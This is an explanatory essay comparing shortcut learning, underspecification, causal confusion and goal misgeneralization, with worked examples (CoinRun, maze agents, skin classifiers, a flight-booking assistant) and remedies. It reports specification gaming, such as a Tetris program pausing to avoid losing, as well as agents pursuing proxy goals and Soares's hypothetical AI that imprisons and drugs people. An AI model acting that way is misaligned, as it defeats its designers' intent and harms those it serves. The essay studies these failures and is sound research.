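Some systems fit one of the names but not another. The Tetris program is an example of shortcut learning only. The driving model is causally confused but has no misgeneralized goal. The agents with spare keys and shields have misgeneralized goals but aren't causally confused. They didn't mistake a correlate for a cause, because keys do open chests and shields do stop monsters. They overvalued a means to the reward, which Langosco and colleagues call an instrumental goal. These agents are evidence against the claim that goal misgeneralization always results from causal confusion.

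The brake light is hard to place in the first column. If the driver reacts only to things the camera records, a model that ignores the light could predict braking as well as any other model, and the pipeline is underspecified. If the driver also reacts to something the camera misses, such as a siren, the light carries extra information and the model with the best test score has to use it, so the problem would be structural.

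The shortcut column supports the view less, because every answer in it is "yes". For the reinforcement learning cases of goal misgeneralization, this follows from the definitions. An agent with a misgeneralized goal does well in training and badly after a shift that the intended policy would have handled, which is also what makes a rule a shortcut. The two questions are therefore not independent, and calling a failure "goal misgeneralization" is partly a more specific way of calling it a shortcut. Underspecification is more separate, because it can exist without any failure when a pipeline happens to return the intended rule.

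### The program that paused Tetris

Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning because they compare what a system does with what people wanted. They say that reward functions contain unexpected shortcuts, which machines exploit by following the reward as written instead of as intended. On this account, a loophole in a reward is like the metal token in the hospital X-rays, since both let a system score well without doing the intended task.

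However, the Tetris program fits their formal definition of a shortcut poorly. A shortcut should pass i.i.d. tests and fail on different data. Pausing avoids defeat in any game of Tetris, so testing on different games with the same objective would not expose the problem. A person could see it by watching one training game.

Alignment researchers put the case in a different category because the program did what its objective favored. Shah and colleagues explain the division with three kinds of objective, adapted from earlier work by Ortega and others. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build into the training signal, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behavior. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed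 objectives.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a gap between the ideal objective and the revealed one, wherever the gap arose. The Tetris program and the CoinRun agent both have this gap, which arose in Tetris when people chose the objective and in CoinRun during learning. "Underspecification" describes how many different models could have come out of training, and doesn't compare objectives.

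This supports the idea that the names are based on different comparisons, but it also shows that the third view's account of goal misgeneralization is too simple. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, running past the coin would be reward misspecification. The name therefore depends on the training signal as well as on the agent's behavior.

### Ink, rulers and skin types

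The papers disagree most sharply about skin-lesion classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate structural failure with a classifier that relied on surgical ink. The example comes from a 2019 study by Winkler and others.

Shah and colleagues cite the same study in their appendix on goal misgeneralization. Their main example is a classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. They give its intended goal as "Detect tumors" and its misgeneralized goal as "Detect rulers", and add that Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with "patches". Elsewhere in the paper, they say that goal misgeneralization arises because feedback is underspecified. Together, these claims imply that underspecification caused the ink failure, which D'Amour and colleagues had chosen as an example of a different cause.

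The two accounts can be reconciled if "underspecified" has a looser meaning in one of them. Suppose a classifier that uses the ink correctly labels about 95 percent of held-out photographs, and one that ignores it correctly labels about 90 percent. If a predictor must come within 1 point of the best to count as near-optimal, only the first qualifies and the problem is structural. If 5 points is close enough, both qualify and the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues require near-optimal performance, while Shah and colleagues require only that both functions perform well on the training data.

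The stricter meaning is more informative here. When ink improves accuracy, a developer who keeps raising the test score will push the classifier to rely on it, whereas raising the score doesn't favor the bad rule when two rules tie. Rulers may improve accuracy too, if doctors mostly measure the lesions that already worry them.

A skin classifier can have other defects with other causes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, changing only the random initial weights of the fine-tuned layer, and compared their accuracy on different skin types. To test whether chance could explain the differences between copies, they shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. For one type, with 798 images, shuffling produced variation as large as the real variation only 3 percent of the time. For the other three types they tested, the figures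 were between 29 and 54 percent.

They call these results exploratory. If the results were due to chance alone and the four tests were independent, at least one test would reach the 3 percent level about 11 percent of the time. The result is weak evidence of underspecification, but the experiment illustrates that a verdict about underspecification applies to a particular defect, not to the whole classifier.

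### When every copy fails alike

D'Amour and colleagues retrain with new seeds to tell structural failures from underspecification, but this test gives a misleading answer for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization in their games was consistent across multiple seeds. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found the same failure when averaging over ten seeds.

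CoinRun's training pipeline is underspecified, because an agent that sought the coin could have earned full reward in every training level. Someone who applied the seed test mechanically would wrongly conclude that the problem is structural, because inductive bias appears to favor the same proxy each time. D'Amour and colleagues leave this possibility open when they call the test conservative. To describe a training setup, one therefore has to establish whether the intended rule and a bad one perform equally well in training, and then whether chance or a consistent bias determines which one the model learns.

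Agreement between seeds also depends on the test. The 100 maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a yellow line looked fairly uniform when they chose between a yellow gem and a red line, but they split when the line was green. The researchers suspected that the textured backgrounds caused this difference, because their colors are unevenly distributed across the three color channels. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red line and a green one, these agents divided about evenly, although many had no strong preference. CoinRun agents that all run past the coin might also differ on a test that hasn't been tried.

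A small number of seeds can also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a further 512 agents to find a white line and tested each on 11 different choices between two objects, with 1,000 levels per choice. Only one agent was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If an outcome occurs once in 512 training runs, ten runs have about a 2 percent chance of including it. Consistent results across a few seeds are good evidence of what a pipeline usually produces, but weak evidence about the exceptions.

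### Soares's objection to the word

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that "goal misgeneralization" combines two problems that need different solutions. He imagines two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness. Once it is powerful, it locks everyone in separate cells and gives them opiates. The second acted as it did in training because of a balance of other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, and never aimed at happiness. In deployment the balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on those other goals.

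To fix the first system, developers would have to make its concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. To fix the second, they would have to make it care about one particular concept at all. Soares worries that combining the problems makes both easier to dismiss, because people may assume that a smarter system will understand what "happy" means and overlook that understanding a concept doesn't make a system pursue it.

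He considers "misgeneralization" a misleading word for both cases, especially the second. Primates that became smart enough to invent condoms had no concept of genetic fitness guiding them, so they could not have extended one wrongly.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that Soares was treating generalization as a mental act by the AI. Byrnes used the word neutrally, to mean whatever a system does in situations other than those where it received feedback. For him, the "mis" meant only that the result differed from what the programmer intended, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing.

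Another commenter, Joe, accepted that this usage was not entirely wrong but found it unhelpful, because the word suggests that a natural correct generalization exists. The complaint is Joe's, though it is often linked with Soares's post. He suggested "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people would take it to mean malicious generalization.

Joe's point applies to every case in the table. In CoinRun, seeking the coin is the natural continuation and going right is an error only because of what the designers intended, not because of anything in the training levels. The definition of a shortcut depends on intentions in the same way. Byrnes's reply is enough to defend the word, as long as people remember whose standard it refers to.

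A member of the team behind the reinforcement learning definition disagreed with Soares's grouping. They argued that if developers reward a system for making people happy and it does so with opiates, it is doing well on its training objective, so the first case is misspecification and only the second is goal misgeneralization. They conceded that it is questionable to extend a reward function beyond the situations in training. The opiate case requires this, because whether it is misspecification depends on whether the reward would have counted drugged prisoners as happy.

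Another reply in defense of the term was that it describes behavior, not what the system wants internally. This is close to the third view. A name for how failures look from outside will group failures with different internal causes, just as "fever" covers different infections. But Soares's two problems differ in what the system learned, so on the third view the older terms should be able to distinguish them.

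At least in the small examples available, none of the four names indicates whether a system has one wrong target or a mixture of targets that happened to balance. The Monster Gridworld agent resembles Soares's second system, since it valued apples and shields in proportions that worked only while monsters were around. The CoinRun agent is closer to the first, with a single simple target that coincided with the intended one. Both agents learned shortcuts in underspecified settings, and neither was causally confused in the narrow sense.

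## Whether a wrong goal can be told apart from a missing capability

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization, and the argument that a wrong goal is more dangerous than a missing capability, assume that researchers can tell the two apart. Telling them apart is easy if a system's goal is stored in one known place, but much harder in a neural network, where nobody wrote the goal down.

### A goal made of three numbers

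The flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe is a clear example of a wrong goal that can be told apart from a missing capability. Alice's own weights on cost, number of stops and night travel are [−1, −5, −3], but the assistant learned [1, −5, 2] from two of her past choices. The table shows the scores under both sets of weights for the flights in those choices and in a new list made up for illustration.

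| List | Flight | Alice's weights | Assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First past choice | Cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second past choice | Cost 8, nonstop, night | −11 | 10 |
| | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New list | Cost 4, nonstop, day | −4 | 4 |
| | Cost 6, nonstop, day | −6 | 6 |
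| | Cost 8, nonstop, night | −11 | 10 |

In both past choices, Alice took the first flight, which scores highest under either set of weights. From the new list, the assistant books the flight she would like least.

The past choices give little information about how Alice weighs cost and night travel, because she took the only nonstop flight each time. If *c*, *s* and *n* are the weights on cost, stops and night travel, her choices require only that 3*c* ≥ *s*, *n* − *c* ≥ *s* and *n* + *c* ≥ *s*. If *s* is −5, *c* and *n* can each be positive or negative.

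The weights are the assistant's goal, and its capabilities are everything else, such as reading the three features and comparing totals. Setting the weights to [1, 0, 0] would make it book the most expensive flight. No setting would make it choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. The weights could be set to match Alice's, so the assistant is capable of doing what she wants but has the wrong goal.

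This diagnosis depends on being able to read the weights. A second assistant could have exactly Alice's weights but misunderstand the data, taking a listed price of *x* to mean 10 − *x* and mistaking night flights for day flights and vice versa. It would book the same flight as the first assistant from each of the three lists. The second assistant's failure is one of capability, because it has the right goal but false beliefs about the flights. The bookings alone would not reveal this difference.

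### Reward and belief

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. Without knowing how rational an agent is, we can't uniquely divide its policy into a reward function and a planning algorithm. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong about the agent's true preferences.

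Moving the coin in CoinRun shows whether an agent heads for the coin or the end of the level, but the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains no matter how many environments researchers observe. They conclude that researchers have to add assumptions they can't get from observation.

Researchers who diagnose goal misgeneralization usually assume that the agent still has the skills it showed in training. This is reasonable in the cheese maze, because the test mazes have the same kind of walls and only the cheese has moved. The assumption is less safe when the new conditions also change what the agent sees.

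Even under the strong assumption that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, its past behavior leaves some uncertainty about what it will do in new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes this assumption and derives bounds on how well such predictions can be made.

The forum comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* makes a more basic objection, that the distinction between goals and capabilities depends on which theory of behavior is used. It points out that reinforcement learning separates rewards from beliefs, while active inference does not. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring its observations into line with its expectations. In this theory, a preference for warmth is an expectation of being warm. If there is "no ontological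 distinction between reward and belief", a wrong goal and a wrong belief are the same kind of error.

But two things of the same kind can still respond differently to evidence. If someone explained to the second assistant that it has the prices reversed and has confused night with day, and it accepted the correction, it would start booking the flights Alice wants. The same explanation wouldn't change which flights the first assistant books, because it already reads the data correctly.

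This is a practical test only for systems that can take in a correction. Researchers can't explain anything to the CoinRun agent, so they can only train it further, which may change its goal as well as its beliefs.

### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition on a simpler question than which reward a policy pursues. They ask whether the pursuit of some reward explains its behavior better than fixed responses do. The method comes from earlier work by Orseau and others. An "agent" here is a policy that pursues a reward, and a "device" is one that simply maps each observation to an action. The test looks at a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces, and has four steps:

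1. List the possible rewards *R* and the possible devices *d*, and give each a prior probability, η_agt(*R*) or η_dev(*d*).
2. For each reward, calculate the probability p_agt(τ | *R*) that an agent pursuing it would produce the trajectory. Do the same for each device.
3. Average these probabilities, weighted by the priors. The agent mixture is p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*), and the device mixture is p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*).
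4. Compare the two mixtures. The policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

If the agent explanation wins, the probabilities from the second step also indicate which rewards the policy is most likely to be pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible reward was for reaching a particular square. The devices could see only the type of square directly ahead of them. The table gives the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

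| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

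A rough calculation shows why the agent explanation does so well in the first row. Picking one goal at random from 400 squares has a negative log probability of ln 400, or about 6.0. Picking 15 moves in a row, each from four options, has a negative log probability of 15 × ln 4, or about 20.8. A single goal accounts for the whole route, so the agent explanation has the lower total. No single goal accounts for a random walk, and there the device explanation's total is lower by about 3, which makes it roughly e³, or 20, times as likely.

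The test worked as intended, but on an easy problem. The researchers wrote the trajectories by hand instead of training a network to produce them. Their misgeneralizing policy always took the shortest path to the old position, and their incapable one moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across the memorized path by chance. They included nothing in between, such as a policy that drifts toward the corner and often gets stuck.

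The result also depends on which devices the researchers allow. A device that could see its own coordinates could store a move for every square and follow the shortest path perfectly. The researchers would then have to rule it out by giving it a low prior probability, and there is no agreed way to set that probability.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They did not run the calculation on their CoinRun or maze agents. In those games, the diagnosis therefore depends on people watching the agents and finding a goal that fits their behavior.

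### Newer measures of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. For each possible level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, to assume nothing else about the mouse. They then find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's behavior.

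Here the best predictor also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin flip would average ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

The score doesn't separate goals from capabilities. A mouse that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell might score 0.19, and so might a mouse with a perfect sense of smell and only a mild interest in cheese. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69, because its behavior is as predictable as that of a mouse that always went to it.

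The score also applies only to the conditions in which researchers measure it. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would score about the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Langosco and colleagues, and suggest that testing how a system responds to interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

One of their experiments shows how the measure can suggest a goal that is too narrow. They rewarded a policy for reaching any square in a region and made the region larger. The policy was optimal for that reward, but it always went to the nearest rewarded squares. The score for the actual reward fell as the region grew, while the score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the policy behaved as if only the nearest squares were rewarded.

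*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. Its measure is the ratio of their probabilities of producing the policy in question.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures fail to isolate goal-directedness from capability. Their own measure is

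GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, and full use of the model's capabilities would average 18 cm. If the model averages 17.4 cm, its GD is 2.4/3, or 0.8. A model with poor capabilities can still score 1 by making full use of them. A negative score means doing worse than chance, as the sphere agent did when it followed the anti-expert.

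It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. In one part, the model only had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on the number of measurements. They then simulated the towers a model with those errors would build. All eight models they tested in spring 2025 took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when they only had to estimate the height. Most did not fully use their capabilities on every task.

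This measure comes closer than the others to the condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, because it can show that a system has a capability it isn't using. But it doesn't show what the system is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement.

The method also needs a situation in which the system uses the capability. To use it to test whether the CoinRun agent can go to a coin in the middle of a level, researchers would first need a task that makes the agent try.

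Another approach measures how consistent a system's errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same problems at least 30 times each and divided the error into squared bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them. They treat bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and variance as incoherence. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They infer that failures on harder tasks will look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

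Bias is a doubtful measure of wrong goals. Suppose a model's code passes a software test with probability *p*, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The expected squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance's share of the error is *p*. If the model never passes the test, all of its error is bias, even if it fails only because it lacks the skill. Splitting error into bias and variance separates consistent from inconsistent failures, but both a wrong goal and a missing capability can cause consistent failures.

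### What quick tuning counts as a capability

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with what learning it from scratch would take. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of extra data.

They define goals in the same terms as capabilities. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goals are therefore the capabilities a model displays without tuning, and identifying a misgeneralized goal means comparing what the model does with what it could easily be doing. The flight-booking assistant fits this definition because changing three numbers would make it serve Alice.

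It also allows the snow detector to have a goal, because the classifier needs no tuning to separate pictures with snow from pictures without it. Whether this is goal *misgeneralization* depends on how quickly the classifier could learn to tell wolves from huskies.

Suppose that learning to do this from scratch takes 10,000 pictures. One snow detector is built on a network that has already learned to recognize many animals, and it needs 50 more pictures. Another started from random parameters and needs 9,000. They give the same answers, but only the first has a misgeneralized goal, because the second lacks the capability. If a third needed 3,000 pictures, it would be unclear which kind of failure it had, because the definition doesn't specify how quick the tuning has to be.

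The first two networks do differ, since the first already contains useful information about animals that it isn't using. But the difference lies in what they learned before, and someone watching them classify pictures could not see it. It also has nothing to do with planning or acting over time, which was the best reason for treating the maze agent differently from a classifier. Quick tuning makes the definition precise enough to test, but the definition then covers some of the cases that skeptics use to argue that the term is redundant.

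### Looking inside the networks

If behavior can't settle which goal a system has, its internal workings might. But in the CoinRun agent, two parts of the network seemed to point to different goals. The critic, which estimates future reward and is therefore the obvious place to look for a goal, gave the highest value to the spot just before the end wall. The actor, which chooses moves, ran through that wall once it was permeable.

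Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and warn that an actor could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

One can still define the agent's goal behaviorally, as whatever its actor pursues, but "goal" then means little more than the habit of moving right.

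Other agents seem to have several goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for choosing one over another. The researchers tentatively suggest that small details of the environment act as unintended instructions.

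Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found something similar in a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the upper-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, and was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close by. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the choice point to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

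The researchers then looked for channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and found 11 among the 128 at one layer. To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a location they chose.

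This is the strongest evidence so far that a trained agent can have a capability and not use it. The network represented where the cheese was and could steer by it, yet the agent sometimes went to the corner. Editing one activation is also a very quick kind of tuning, like changing a weight in the flight-booking assistant. But the edits worked only partly. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

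The finding may not apply to an agent trained with the cheese always in the same corner. The maze agent had to find the cheese within a region, so learning what cheese looks like was useful. In CoinRun, where the coin never moved during training, Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent did not represent the coin. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the maze agent would then be a better example of goal misgeneralization than the more famous CoinRun agent.

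Researchers have also tried to read a system's beliefs to see whether they explain its mistakes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had an open-weight OpenAI language model find its way across grids. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Those moves seem to come from a mistaken map rather than a wrong goal.

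Some of this agreement is probably accidental, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often shorten the route. In the most maze-like grids, where the model made the most mistakes, agreement was only 37.4 percent. Changing the model's internal activity at the places and single layers where the researchers had read the map also had no effect on its moves, so the model may not have been using that map.

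The same model also showed what looks like a small wrong goal. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Few of its moves in these grids were wrong, but 75 percent of the wrong ones were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One system can make both kinds of error, and a single overall score would not distinguish them.

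Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and doubt that inspecting a model's internals will help. In their example, a mouse that goes to cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its parameters did no better than chance.

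That experiment shows that goals can be hard to read from raw parameters. Mini and colleagues succeeded by running their network on mazes and watching its activity change, which the classifiers could not do. The question about the mouse is harder to dismiss, but researchers rarely need a complete answer. To diagnose the maze agent, they only need to know whether it will go to the cheese or the corner when the two are apart, and they can test this by moving the cheese.

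Choosing a good goal takes skill, which further complicates the distinction. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves targets and then plan how to reach them. The thesis calls the split between goals and capabilities a sensible way to describe behavior. But to judge whether a target is worth pursuing, such an agent has to know whether and how it can get there, which depends on its capabilities. An agent that judges this badly will choose bad targets and fail to reach good ones, so improving its judgment reduces both kinds of failure.

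## Whether the remedies differ

If the four names describe one phenomenon, a remedy developed under one name should also work on failures described by the others. Success wouldn't prove that the failures are the same, because one remedy can help with failures that have different causes. A remedy that worked on one kind of failure but not another would be more informative. Researchers have seldom tested this directly, so the comparison depends mostly on how the remedies work and what they need.

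### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied how many levels had the coin in a random place. Random coins in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The original agents had already trained on 100,000 different levels, but none of those levels separated the coin from the wall. Longer training episodes also fixed the shield-collecting agents that Shah and colleagues studied, because the longer episodes included situations without monsters.

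The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in a random place within a region at the upper right, and tried regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because a small region hardly penalizes the proxy. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner will often run into it.

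The proportion of exceptions needed to prevent misgeneralization depends on the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, from 0.001 to 10 percent. In their corner maze and their version of Keys and Chests, agents trained in the standard way misgeneralized until the share reached about 10 percent. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 percent was enough. Training for much longer made agents slightly more robust in the dish game, which fits their theorem because longer training should make agents less likely to learn a policy that is nearly optimal but wrong.

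The same remedy suits a classifier, since photographs of cows on beaches would penalize a rule that responds to grass.

The timing of the extra training may also matter. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then on another still valued the colors and shapes of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new one less. In a simplified version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises both until the total reaches a fixed level. If that level is 4, training on red crosses makes red worth 2 and the cross shape worth 2. A red ring is already worth 2, so training on red rings adds only 1 to red and 1 to the ring shape. The agent then values a red ring at 4 and a red cross at 5, so it would still choose the old target.

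Those numbers are only illustrative, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well. But they show why rewarding the right goal later may not remove the wrong one. In the second stage, the agent never had to choose between a ring and a cross, whereas a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle penalizes running past it.

More varied training data also can't supply information that a model never receives. For example, a person wearing shorts might buy ice cream 90 percent of the time in sunny weather and 25 percent of the time otherwise. The model's input includes the shorts but not the weather. In a place where 80 percent of the days when the person wears shorts are sunny, the right prediction is 77 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25). Where only 20 percent are sunny, it is 38 percent. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both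 places will predict 57.5 percent, which is wrong in each. Adding more places only changes the average. The relationship between the input and the right answer differs from place to place, which researchers call concept shift.

Labeling each example with its location would help. A model that only observes might also infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen, but it can't test its guesses by intervening. Even an accurate prediction can be a poor guide to action. People wearing shorts may be more likely to want ice cream, for example, but giving someone shorts won't make them want it.

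This limit matches the distinction D'Amour and colleagues drew between structural failures and underspecification. The CoinRun agent's input includes the coin, and going to it works in every level, so more varied training data can fix the problem. Variety can't fix the shorts model, because its input lacks the information it needs. Whether variety works therefore depends on what the input contains, so it may fix both a wrong goal and a shortcut, or neither.

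### Learning several rules and choosing between them

Varied training needs labels or rewards from the new conditions, and these may be scarce. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed a method that needs only a few. They designed it for underspecified data, and their set of near-optimal functions is essentially the F* of D'Amour and colleagues. One of their examples uses chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

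Their network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. The method has two stages:

1. **Diversify.** Every head learns to label the training data correctly. At the same time, training pushes the heads' answers on unlabeled data from the new conditions toward statistical independence. An optional third term keeps each head from giving the same answer to everything.
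2. **Disambiguate.** The method finds the new examples on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head with the most right answers.

Training two heads to make independent predictions works better than training them to disagree. Suppose the new data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that always contradicted the animal classifier would disagree with it on every picture but still use the same feature. A head that classifies by background agrees with it on exactly half, so one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues minimize mutual information, which is 0 for the animal and background heads but ln 2, or about 0.69, for two heads that always agree or always disagree. A single labeled picture of a cow on sand is then enough to tell which head to keep.

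Training many ordinary copies of a network would not achieve this, because each copy has the same bias toward simple rules. CoinRun agents with different seeds all ran past the coin for the same reason.

In tests where the misleading cue matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 labels from the new conditions than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, a standard test with misleading backgrounds, it improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures by more than 15 percent. The method can't help when only one kind of rule does well in training, as with a skin-lesion classifier that must use surgical ink to reach the best score.

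Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun, using candidate rewards instead of classifiers. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each, which gives the agent one bit of information.

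After another 100,000 time steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which maximized the average of the two candidate rewards without asking anyone, collected the coin in 65.42 percent. An agent can compromise this way by trying to reach both the coin and the wall, but a classifier cannot, because it must label the picture either a cow or a camel.

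Armstrong and colleagues cite "Diversify and Disambiguate" but did not test ACE against its method. ACE is proprietary, so others cannot easily check how it arrives at its candidates. The ACE agent was also trained on levels with moved coins and the standard agent was not, which may account for some of the gain.

Still, both methods use unlabeled data from the new conditions to find rival explanations of the old data, and a person then chooses the right one. One method is for underspecified images and the other is for CoinRun, so their similarity supports the skeptic's view that the underlying problem is the same.

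### Intervening to find the cause

De Haan and colleagues' remedy for causal confusion also generates rival explanations and tests them, but the rivals are causal graphs. If an imitator receives *n* variables, such as the pedestrian and the brake light, each may or may not influence the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. The method represents a graph *G* as a list of ones and zeros. With the pedestrian first and the light second, (1, 0) means that only the pedestrian influences the action.

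A single network learns a policy for every graph. In training, the method repeatedly picks a random *G* and sets every variable marked 0 to zero. The network then predicts the expert's action from the remaining variables and *G*. Afterwards, the method looks for the right graph in one of two ways:

- In expert-query mode, it runs policies for various graphs, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there.
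- In policy-execution mode, it runs the policies and compares the total reward each one earns, without consulting the expert.

With 30 variables there are more than a billion graphs, too many to test separately. The method instead estimates a weight for each variable from the results so far and tries promising graphs more often.

In two control tasks, policy execution found the correct graph after tens of episodes and nearly matched an imitator trained without the misleading variable. The expert-query method also helped, and it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, an earlier technique that queries an expert about the states an imitator reaches. DAgger took hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. In Atari games, policy execution worked well but expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues think the queries failed because agreement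 with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The method assumes that each input variable measures one thing. When the researchers mixed the variables of one control task together, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Ignoring any one variable then meant losing a little information about everything. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 variables, which lowered performance somewhat.

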